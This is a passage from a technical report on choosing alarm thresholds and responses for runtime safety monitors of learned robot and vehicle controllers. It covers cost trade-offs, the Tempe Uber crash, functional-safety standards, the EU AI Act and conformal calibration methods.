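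With 14% of runs failing, the monitor's highest acceptable false positive rate was 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen its threshold to give 5%. To meet the 1.0% limit, 93% of its alarms had to be correct (a precision of 93%), but only about 66% were. Even if a detector recognized every failure at the first step, false alarms would be acceptable in only about 3% of successful runs.

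The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing, the usual measures, across several test sets, but none of 15 comparisons established that acting on their alarms had a lower cost than never intervening. Choosing thresholds to minimize cost directly left five of eight combinations of monitor and response with no alarms in the test. In three of six tests on weakened policies, which failed more often, one type of monitor had a slightly lower cost than no intervention.

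All the failures in these experiments were simulated runs that reached the time limit, so a missed failure wasted only a little time. L would be much larger for a robot that could injure someone, so many more false alarms would be acceptable.

### Harms without a price and risks without data

Some people object that nobody can say how many false stops a death is worth. Even ordinary business losses are hard to price, as Renault and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark. The costs also vary. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where the balance between a premature alarm and a late one changes with the workload and the available treatments. In a factory that makes carbon-fiber parts, the cost of rejecting a part late depends on the type of defect, which nobody knows at the time of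 the decision.

Every threshold implies a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one failure, even if the operator never states it. An operator who can't put a value on a collision can still say whether 40 more false stops would be acceptable to prevent one more collision. Asking this question for each step between neighboring alarm rules is often enough to choose one. It also exposes thresholds that nobody would defend, such as a 50% alarm threshold on a machine that can kill.

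A wide range for a cost is often precise enough to choose a rule. With one violation in 10,000 episodes, the early rule in the invented example has the lowest cost whenever a violation costs more than 4,000 false stops, so an operator who knows only that a violation costs between 5,000 and 50,000 false stops can choose the early rule. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked their result this way by varying the value of a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. At every value, the monitor that watches for a stalled arm cost more than never intervening. If the best rule changes within the range, the operator knows which cost to investigate further.

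The 2026 study of changing costs tested on artificial data whether a decision rule can learn the true costs in operation. It kept the classifier fixed and updated only the rule for when to decide. The updates made the rules more robust when the balance of costs shifted. But some of the methods require data on how each series would have continued, which nobody can observe after an alarm has stopped the run. Others learn from the cost of each decision, so a safety monitor would have to learn the cost of a miss from real violations. Learning the cost of a false stop this way is much more acceptable.

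Another objection is that the probabilities are as uncertain as the costs. With a threshold of 0.11%, the monitor has to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. A forest of 100 voting trees can't do this, because its score moves in steps of 1%. Even with a finer score, checking that about one alarm in 900 is right would take many thousands of alarms. At such low risks, an operator should choose between rules by their measured error counts, as in the three-rule example, rather than treat the score as a probability.

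The base rate is uncertain, but it can also be treated as a range. If 3,000 test episodes passed without a violation, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Suppose the operator considers any rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 plausible. The early rule then has the lowest expected cost once a violation costs as much as about 400 false stops at the highest rate, or 4,000 at the lowest. If a violation costs more than 4,000 false stops, the early rule is right throughout the range. If it costs 1,000, the answer depends on the base rate, and more testing could change the decision.

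Where people can't agree on how many false stops are as bad as one missed violation, they can set a hard limit on misses and choose the rule that meets it with the fewest false stops. If the monitor may miss at most 10% of violations, only the early rule in the example qualifies. The operator should still work out the tradeoff this choice implies, which is that one missed violation is as bad as at least 40 false stops in the first deployment and at least 4,000 in the second.

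The limit can instead apply to the number of violations that remain. Allowing violations in at most one in 1,000 episodes would again require the early rule for the first agent, but the second agent would meet this limit without a monitor. Showing that a rule meets either kind of limit requires enough violations in the test data or a calibration method that guarantees a bound on the error. A limit of zero misses is rarely workable, because only stopping every run at the start is sure to meet it unless the monitor can recognize every danger with certainty.

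## How the criticality of the deployment changes the criterion

Zolfagharian and colleagues match each of SMARLA's three alarm rules to a kind of deployment. They recommend using the upper bound of the confidence interval, which triggers the earliest alarm, where early detection is vital and some false alarms are acceptable. They recommend the mean where accuracy matters more than speed, and the lower bound, which triggers the latest alarm, where the operator must avoid false alarms and late detection would not have severe consequences.

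With 100 voting trees, these three rules suit only cases where the harm averted is between two thirds and 1.5 times the harm of a false stop. If a violation is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, all three fire far too late, and the operator has to lower the threshold.

The advice also doesn't cover deployments where a late alarm and a false alarm are both severe. Zolfagharian and colleagues mostly treat a false alarm as an unnecessary interruption. For example, they describe stopping as the conservative choice that puts safety first when the agent enters an unfamiliar state, but stopping isn't always safe. In one of their own examples, a car about to hydroplane should slow down before its tires lose contact with the road. Braking hard a few seconds later, when the tires have lost their grip, can put the car into a skid.

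### When stopping is dangerous

An operator therefore has to assess both the harm from a violation and the harm from the intervention. A robot arm that locks its joints is usually safe, but a car that stops in a fast lane is not. Switching off a grid controller during an overload does not end the overload. And if a pump is giving a patient a drug to maintain their blood pressure, stopping the pump can make the pressure collapse.

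The table below gives one invented example for each combination of low and high stakes. It measures harm in needless stops of a warehouse cart and assumes that stopping averts 90% of the harm from a violation. A dangerous stop can hurt someone even if the alarm was right, so the thresholds use C/(rL), the version of the formula in which every stop does harm. The last column assumes that one more observation would show for certain whether a violation is coming, but that waiting for it would cut the harm averted to 80%.

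| Deployment | Harm of violation | Harm of stop | Threshold, now or never | Threshold if waiting is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart may knock over a crate | 5 | 1 | 22% | 67% |
| Robot arm may strike a worker | 10,000 | 1 | 0.011% | 0.1% |
| Car in fast traffic may touch a lane marking | 5 | 100 | Never stop | Never stop |
| Drug pump may give an overdose | 10,000 | 2,000 | 22% | 67% |

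For the robot arm, high criticality calls for the earliest alarm rule that still lets the arm do useful work, as the usual intuition suggests. With a threshold this low, the operator should choose the rule by counting errors.

For the cart, a moderate threshold is good enough, and the operator can wait for better evidence. With a slightly wrong threshold, the operator loses a few crates or a few minutes, which doesn't justify months of testing.

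The car should never make an emergency stop to avoid touching a lane marking, even if the monitor predicts contact with certainty. The operator should disconnect this alarm from the brakes and use it to correct the steering or just to keep a record.

The pump has the same thresholds as the cart because an overdose and a broken crate are each five times as bad as a needless stop of the machine involved. But each mistake with the pump does 2,000 times as much harm. High criticality here makes a better monitor and a less harmful response more valuable, but it doesn't call for an earlier alarm. If the pump could fall back to a fixed dose and call a nurse, reducing the harm of an intervention from 2,000 to 20, the now-or-never threshold would fall to about 0.2% and early alarms would be right again. Until such a response exists, the operator should gather evidence until the last useful moment,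 less a margin for a slow response.

Where a false stop can cause the same kind of accident as a miss, the operator can compare alarm rules by the total number of accidents. Take the early, middle and late rules from the earlier cost example, with false positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and suppose again that one false stop in 200 causes a collision. In a million episodes:

| Collisions without a monitor | Early rule | Middle rule | Late rule |
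|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one episode in 100) | about 750 | about 1,550 | about 4,000 |
| 100 (one episode in 10,000) | about 255 | about 65 | about 45 |

The early rule is best for the agent that crashes often. For the safer agent, it prevents 95 collisions but causes about 250, so the road would be safer with no monitor. Collisions are equally severe in both rows, so an operator who chose the early rule because collisions are serious would be wrong in the case of the safer agent.

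### What the delay did in the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

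| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system recognizes an emergency |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
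| 0.02 | The human operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers built in the one-second gap between recognizing the emergency and responding because they were concerned about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over in the meantime, but the system did not alert her when the second began.

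If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

By a rough calculation, a car traveling at 44 mph that has to build up its braking within those limits must start braking about 2.1 seconds before the collision to stop in time. With the one-second delay, the system had to recognize the emergency about 3.1 seconds ahead. It did so 1.2 seconds ahead, which was too late to avoid the crash even without the delay.

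Braking at 1.2 seconds within the same limits would still have lowered the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the brakes would have reached full force sooner and lowered it to about 23 mph. The slow build-up of braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

Late recognition did more harm than either. Every time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. According to Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

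The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers have to expect false alarms. But it criticized the delay, combined with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, for removing a layer of protection. Its formal finding was that the braking decision had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

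Uber's design relied on a person to cover the second in which the system did nothing, but she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Waiting for better evidence adds little risk only if something else can prevent the harm in the meantime, and an operator has to account for that backup's failures too.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

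After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in hard braking for falsely detected emergencies. This suggests the delay had prevented few needless hard stops, but Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The result therefore does not show how often false alarms would occur at 45 mph, where a needless stop is also more dangerous.

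The worry about needless braking had some basis. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking led to any of these.

### When cars brake for no reason

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the United States because of the opposite error, a false alarm. An update to a test version of its driver-assistance software could interrupt communication between two chips in the car. The system could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, sound a false collision warning and apply the emergency brakes. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

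Within hours of the first complaints, Tesla began to withdraw the update and temporarily switched off collision warnings and emergency braking in the affected cars. This ended the false stops but also removed the protection against real collisions. It may still have been the right choice for a short time, since the driver could brake for a real hazard, while the driver of a following car gets no warning of a false stop. But this depends on the driver paying attention, and the driver in Tempe, who was also supposed to be ready, wasn't watching.

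Raising the alarm threshold might not have helped Tesla, because the fault corrupted the measurements. A monitor that receives a wrong speed can assign very high confidence to a wrong prediction. An operator who estimates the false positive rate only from episodes with working equipment will miss such cases.

Neither the NTSB's report nor Tesla's recall describes the system involved as a reinforcement learning agent. The cases are still relevant because the harm from a false or late alarm depends on the car and the traffic, not on how engineers built the controller.

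### How safety standards grade the stakes

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how well the people involved could avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest to control.

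The grades together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The combination S3, E4 and C3 gives level D, the strictest. Lowering any one of these grades by one lowers the level by one, so S3, E4 and C2 gives level C. Events below level A need only ordinary quality management.

Severity and controllability correspond closely to what this report calls criticality. Exposure is related to the base rate, but it measures how often the situation arises, not how often the agent fails in it.

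Engineers can grade a false alarm in the same way as a miss. If a driverless car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle on a busy highway, a reasonable grading is S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. If it brakes hard for no reason in the same traffic, the driver behind can usually still react, so the grading might be S3, E4 and C2, which gives level C. Both errors would then need strict safety measures. In a car with an attentive driver, the false alarm can get the higher grade, because the driver can compensate for missing braking more easily than for unexpected braking.

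An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function, but it does not translate into an alarm threshold. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. A false alarm from a monitor that is working correctly falls mainly under ISO 21448.

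IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, it defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, by the average probability of a dangerous failure when the function is needed. The last column below applies the calculation from the section on measurement. It gives the number of violations that a test would need, all of them caught, to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below the upper limit for that level:

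| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Violations needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

SMARLA's 32% miss rate on the highway would put it outside even the lowest level. In Mountain-Car it caught all 132 violations, which is enough to support the SIL 1 figure but not the SIL 2 figure. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a real SIL claim also covers hardware and the development process. For functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 also uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

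These levels limit only misses. IEC 61508 counts a failure that triggers the safety function needlessly as a "safe failure", because it puts the equipment into its safe state. The standard also defines a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event, a definition that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reproduces. Both assume that the equipment has a safe state it can reach. A furnace can reach one by shutting down, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe state it can reach in two seconds, in which case a false alarm is not a safe failure.

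IEC 61511 applies the same principles to chemical plants and other process industries. It requires a plant's safety requirements to state, for each safety function, both a safety integrity level (SIL) and a separate limit on the rate of needless shutdowns, called spurious trips. For example, an engineer might specify SIL 2 and no more than one spurious trip in ten years.

Operators of learning agents could copy this practice. It makes them state both limits before looking at test results, and it shows when a monitor isn't good enough. Suppose the operator of the imaginary monitor requires misses below 10% and false alarms below 5%. Only the lowest of its three thresholds meets the limit on misses, but it raises false alarms in 25% of safe episodes, so none qualifies. The operator needs a better monitor or a less harmful response to alarms, and shouldn't settle for the threshold that comes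 closest.

### What the standards on AI say about monitors

The 2024 ISO/IEC report states that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it. Its scope includes the use of conventional safety functions to guard equipment controlled by AI. The report has clauses on detecting when to switch away from an AI component and on supervision that keeps a system within safe limits. But the certification company Nemko notes that the report is non-mandatory guidance, so it can't impose a limit on false alarms.

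A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Comments on the committee draft of its third part, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still described the field as having guidelines but no finished standard for building AI into safety-critical systems. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 has engineers assign AI safety requirements to the AI system during the vehicle's development. There is therefore no general limit on false alarms to copy, and the limit has to come from an analysis of the particular system.

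The hydrogen study also shows how an AI system's role changes the consequences of its errors. The ISO/IEC guidance defines six usage levels for AI. At level A1, the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. At level D, it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. The hydrogen system is at level D. It helps operators understand how leaking gas may spread, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic. A false prediction may distract the operators but can't shut down the plant by itself, and a missed prediction doesn't disable the emergency shutdown. Such a system can therefore warn early with much less risk of harm than one that controls the shutdown.

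*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a different arrangement for cars, pairing an AI component responsible for a level D function with a verified safe state and a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as B. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level D requirement into two level B requirements only if the two parts are independent and both meet level B. If nobody can verify the AI component at all, the monitor has to meet level D alone. The car must also be able to reach the safe state from wherever it is when the alarm sounds. Verifying the monitor shows that it follows its specification, but someone still has to decide how many needless stops the specification should allow.

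### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three of these affect the design of an alarm rule:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.
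- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and intervene or stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state.
- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it.

As amended in 2026, the Act applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as safety components in electricity or water supply. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. They largely don't apply directly to ordinary cars, because the Act leaves requirements for cars to EU vehicle law.

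A false alarm that could hurt someone is a foreseeable risk, so the provider has to include it in the risk assessment along with missed violations. The provider also has to supply a safe way to stop the agent, which means working out what a safe state is. This may be the hardest part of designing a grid controller or a drug pump.

Monitors in the same high-risk class can need different alarm thresholds. A monitor that can shut down a water pump and one that can disconnect a grid controller may both be safety components in that class. If the reservoir is full, a needless pump stop may do no harm for hours, so the alarm can fire early. Disconnecting the grid controller during an overload could cause the blackout that the alarm was meant to prevent. The Act requires both providers to set their test thresholds in advance, but each must derive them from its own system.

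## How to calibrate an alarm so that one kind of error is bounded

An operator who sets a limit on errors, such as missing at most 10% of violations, needs a threshold that will meet that limit in future episodes. A threshold that only just meets it on test data may have done so by luck. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for that possibility, and it works with any score, even one that isn't a calibrated probability.

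### Setting the threshold by rank

To limit false alarms, the operator takes safe episodes that played no part in the monitor's training, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With n episodes and a limit α on the false positive rate, the threshold is the score at rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the monitor raises an alarm when a score goes above it.

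To limit misses, the operator does the same with episodes that ended in a violation, but notes the highest score up to the last useful moment. With a limit ε on the miss rate, the threshold is the score at rank

j = (n + 1)ε, rounded down

and the monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches it.

Here is an invented example with nine episodes of each kind and a limit of 20%:

| Episodes | Highest scores, sorted | Rank | Threshold |
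|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 21, 26, 38, 55% | 8th | 38% |
| With a violation | 18, 24, 33, 41, 52, 60, 68, 77, 90% | 2nd | 24% |

If a tenth safe episode is like the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above 38%, so the chance of a false alarm is two in ten. In the same way, a new violation gets no timely alarm only if its score takes one of the bottom two places, below 24%. Formally, the episodes must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new episodes is equally likely.

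Bounding one kind of error does not limit the other. With the threshold at 38%, the monitor would miss three of the nine violations, and at 24% it would raise false alarms in three of the nine safe episodes. No threshold keeps both error rates in this sample at or below 20%.

The method also needs a minimum number of episodes. With only three violations, j rounds down to zero, and the monitor could guarantee the limit only by raising an alarm in every episode. The minimum is one divided by the limit, minus one, or four episodes for a limit of 20% and 19 for a limit of 5%.

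### Bounding missed violations

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the miss rate of a system that warns drivers of danger. Existing software predicted the paths of nearby vehicles, and the score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted so that vehicles in the direction of travel counted as closer. The researchers calibrated the threshold on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore that contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the 5% target, and the false positive rate was well below 1%. They drew one trajectory from each 20-second scene, so the false positive rate applies to single decisions. A monitor that checks throughout a drive has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

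Their second test used a robot gripper, and the score was a network's estimate of the chance that a grasp would succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms for 4%. The researchers then replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but only because the monitor raised alarms in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. The bound on misses therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate separately.

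Because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, their share of the calibration data doesn't have to match their share in deployment.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) got their unsafe examples from a person who watched a robot's runs and stopped any that looked unsafe. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot comes close enough to a state in which the person stopped an earlier run. About 25 such states can be enough. If the operator needs more warning, the person can stop runs sooner or mark a state several steps before the failure. The bound then applies to alarms at that earlier state.

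These numbers are small compared with the 59 violations, all caught, that an operator needs to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5%. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Feldman and colleagues point out that the true miss rate for any one calibration set varies around this average in a known way. With 19 violations and the threshold at the lowest score, the average miss rate is 5%, but there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. With 59 violations and the same threshold rule, the chance of a true rate above 5% falls to about 5%, which matches the earlier result.

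For a 5% limit, Luo and colleagues' method needs about 30 unsafe examples in practice, which is about half the exact figure of 59. They describe the saving in data as much larger because they compare their method with a general-purpose bound that would need about 600.

### Why most robot monitors bound false alarms

Robot monitors from 2025 and 2026 mostly limit false alarms rather than missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues list six earlier methods with a calibrated alarm or trigger. All six bound false positives, but none bounds the share of failures missed. One reason is that a guarantee on catching failures would also require failed runs for calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes this about its own monitor, which has no such guarantee.

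Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrated a monitor for two-armed robots using only normal runs. The monitor predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next and uses the uncertainty of this prediction as its score. The researchers smoothed the score, took its highest value in each normal run and set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal runs would exceed it.

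The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also has a false-alarm target of 5% of successful runs, and it raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames exceed the threshold. Its designers set that threshold on the same episodes they used to fit the alarm, not on separate calibration episodes, so the 5% target does not bound the false-alarm rate on new runs.

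Limiting false alarms can leave many failures undetected. When Podolinsky and colleagues limited false alarms to 10% by rank, their monitor raised alarms in 9.3% of successful runs on familiar tasks, but it missed 47% of the failures or caught them too late.

The operator should choose which error to bound according to the harm each one does, not according to which episodes are easier to collect. For the robot arm that may strike a worker, the operator should bound misses and accept the false alarms that result. For the warehouse cart, bounding false alarms is usually enough, because it keeps the cart working. For the drug pump, the operator should bound both errors, because either can injure the patient.

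### Testing both limits together

Podolinsky and colleagues used a method called Learn-then-Test to check both limits at once. It treats each of 181 candidate thresholds as unacceptable until the calibration data show otherwise. For each threshold, it counts the successful runs with an alarm and the failed runs with no alarm by the time of failure. It then calculates how likely such low counts would be if the true error rates were exactly at their limits. A threshold passes only if this probability is very small for both errors.

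Testing many thresholds increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to pass at a strict level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance that any unacceptable threshold passes to at most 10%. For example, to pass a 20% limit on the false alarm rate with 80 successful runs, a threshold can cause at most six false alarms (7.5%). To pass a 10% limit, it can cause at most one. From the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one that catches the most failures early. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

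The researchers repeated the procedure 14 times on simulated tasks, with different held-out tasks or random seeds. Each time they had 66 to 90 successful runs and 92 to 120 failed ones for calibration. The last two columns show averages on new episodes of familiar tasks:

| Limit on false alarms | Early detection required | Abstained (of 14) | False alarms | Early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
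| 10% | None certified | 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 65% | 4 | 31.1% | 84.5% |

Both limits held every time the method returned a threshold. But the researchers had set each early-detection requirement to the highest level that at least half of the repetitions could meet, so how often the method returned no threshold partly reflects that choice. An operator who derives the requirement from the stakes may get no threshold. The guarantees are also weak for safety, because a requirement of 35% allows the monitor to miss almost two thirds of failures.

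Stricter limits need more data. Certifying a 5% limit on both kinds of error with this procedure would take at least 117 successful and 117 failed runs, even if the alarm made no errors. An operator who tested only a single threshold, chosen in advance, would need at least 45 of each. On the real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few for the method to be useful.

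They contrast their results with the same monitor's rank-based threshold, which was always available but stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of the repetitions. They think such methods can give a false sense of safety. But a guarantee on the average false positive rate allows some repetitions to exceed the limit. At a limit of 20%, the rank-based threshold had an average false positive rate of 19.2%.

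The joint test kept to the limit more reliably because it left a wide margin. At a limit of 20%, it had a false positive rate of 10.4% and an early detection rate of 58.1%, close to the rank-based threshold's 9.3% and 53.4% at a limit of 10%. This comparison is rough because the joint test's figures cover only the seven repetitions in which it returned a threshold. Even so, the joint test doesn't appear to have made the monitor better at distinguishing failures from successes. Its main benefit is that the operator can use it to find out when the data can't support the required limits.

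The two limits together also imply a minimum precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. With a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and at least 35% of failures caught early, the minimum was 71% in these tests, where more than half of the calibration runs failed. If 5% of runs fail in operation, the same limits guarantee a precision of only 8%.

### Thresholds that change during an episode

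A monitor's score often rises and falls during a normal task. Suppose the score in successful runs is usually about 10% while a robot reaches for a cup and about 40% while it grips the cup. A fixed threshold of 55% avoids most false alarms during the grip, but it also misses a highly unusual score of 35% during the reach.

To allow for this, Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a threshold that varies with time,

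threshold at step t = average score at step t + allowance at step t

They calculate both parts from successful runs. An operator can set the allowances by ranking, as before. For each calibration run, the operator subtracts the average score at each step from the run's score, divides the difference by the usual spread at that step, and records the largest result. The operator then ranks these results to get one multiplier for the whole episode, and multiplies it by the spread at each step to get the allowance.

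The 5% limit has to apply to the largest excess in the whole run, because with a separate 5% limit for each step, false alarms would add up over an episode. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of threshold on household tasks that take a robot more than 8,000 steps on average, and their bound covers a false alarm at any point in a run. However, they tried several limits and reported accuracy at the one that worked best, so an operator who fixes the limit in advance may see lower accuracy.

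A time-varying threshold isn't always better than a fixed one. On Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor with a 10% limit, the time-varying threshold caught 34% of failures early, compared with 53% for the fixed threshold, at almost the same false positive rate. An operator should test both on the same episodes.

### When the calibration no longer applies

Conformal guarantees hold only if new episodes are like those used for calibration. Ward and colleagues warn that changes in the environment, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all break this condition. Retraining the agent can break it too, even if nothing else changes. The operator then has to recalibrate.

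Podolinsky and colleagues tested alarms on tasks that were absent from calibration. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the rank-based threshold raised alarms in 37% of successful runs. The joint test averaged 15.5% and met the limit in five of seven repetitions, probably because of its wider margin, but neither method guarantees the limit on new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore use the false positive rate measured on separate episodes, not the target rate, to decide whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. Their calibration and test episodes came from the same tasks, so they note that even the measured rates may not apply to new tasks.

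A monitor's average miss rate can also meet the limit while its miss rate in some conditions is dangerously high. If 10% of violations happen in rain, a monitor that misses half of those and none of the others has an average miss rate of 5% and so meets a 5% limit. An operator who needs the limit to hold in rain has to calibrate the alarm on enough violations in rain.

Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues explain that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found no sign of strong clustering across 100 random divisions of their data. But they shuffled the data before each division, which would hide a run of misses caused by, say, a week of fog.

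### Alarms that stay valid at every step

The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* needs no calibration episodes. It tests whether a safety argument for the agent still holds in operation. The argument rests on a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a danger value. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. When engineers learn B from data, it may rise on average in operation, for instance because a floor is more slippery than in training.

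The monitor keeps a running measure of evidence, M, which starts at 1. At each step it multiplies M by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where the weight λ is zero or more and depends only on earlier steps. If B doesn't rise on average, neither does M. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per episode, however often the monitor checks and whenever the episode ends.

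A false alarm here is one raised while the certificate still holds, which is different from an alarm in a safe episode. The monitor can also stay silent before a violation. It never sets λ above 1/B, to keep M from becoming negative, so if B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, M can reach at most 10, which is too low for an alarm at the 5% level. The certificate allows a 10% chance of a violation from that starting point, so one such climb is only weak evidence against it.

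The alarm level can also vary with time. In an episode of up to 400 steps, a "patient" version with a 5% limit might start with an alarm level of about 1,100 and lower it to 20 by the end. This still keeps false alarms to 5% but makes early alarms rare. An "impatient" version might start at about 7 and rise to 20. It can raise alarms earlier, but the bound on false alarms rises to about 14%. The paper proves that no preset schedule can start below 20 and still guarantee 5% in every case.

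The bound applies to each episode separately because the monitor resets M at the start of each one. Over 1,000 episodes, a 5% limit allows an average of 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in 1,000 episodes to 5%, the operator could divide the limit equally among them, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 20,000. If the evidence grew by 20% per step, an alarm would then take 55 steps instead of 17. This delay may be acceptable if one false alarm would shut down a whole plant, but the limit per episode is enough if a false alarm only interrupts one delivery.

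## How staged responses and multiple monitors ease the trade-off

If a monitor can trigger only one response, its operator has to choose a single threshold, which sets the balance between needless stops and missed violations. The choice becomes easier if the system also has a mild, reversible response, such as slowing down, taking another measurement or warning a person. The monitor can then trigger that response early, on weak evidence, and wait for stronger evidence before it stops the agent or hands over control.

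### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a delivery robot drives among people and can either slow down or stop. A stop costs 1 unit, whether or not the robot needed it, and averts 90% of the harm from a collision. Slowing down costs 0.1 and averts 50%. A collision does as much harm as ten stops. If p is the risk of a collision, carrying on costs 10p on average, slowing down costs 0.1 + 5p and stopping costs 1 + p:

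| Risk of a collision | Carry on | Slow down | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.01 | Carry on |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.05 | Slow down |
| 15% | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.15 | Slow down |
| 40% | 4.00 | 2.10 | 1.40 | Stop |

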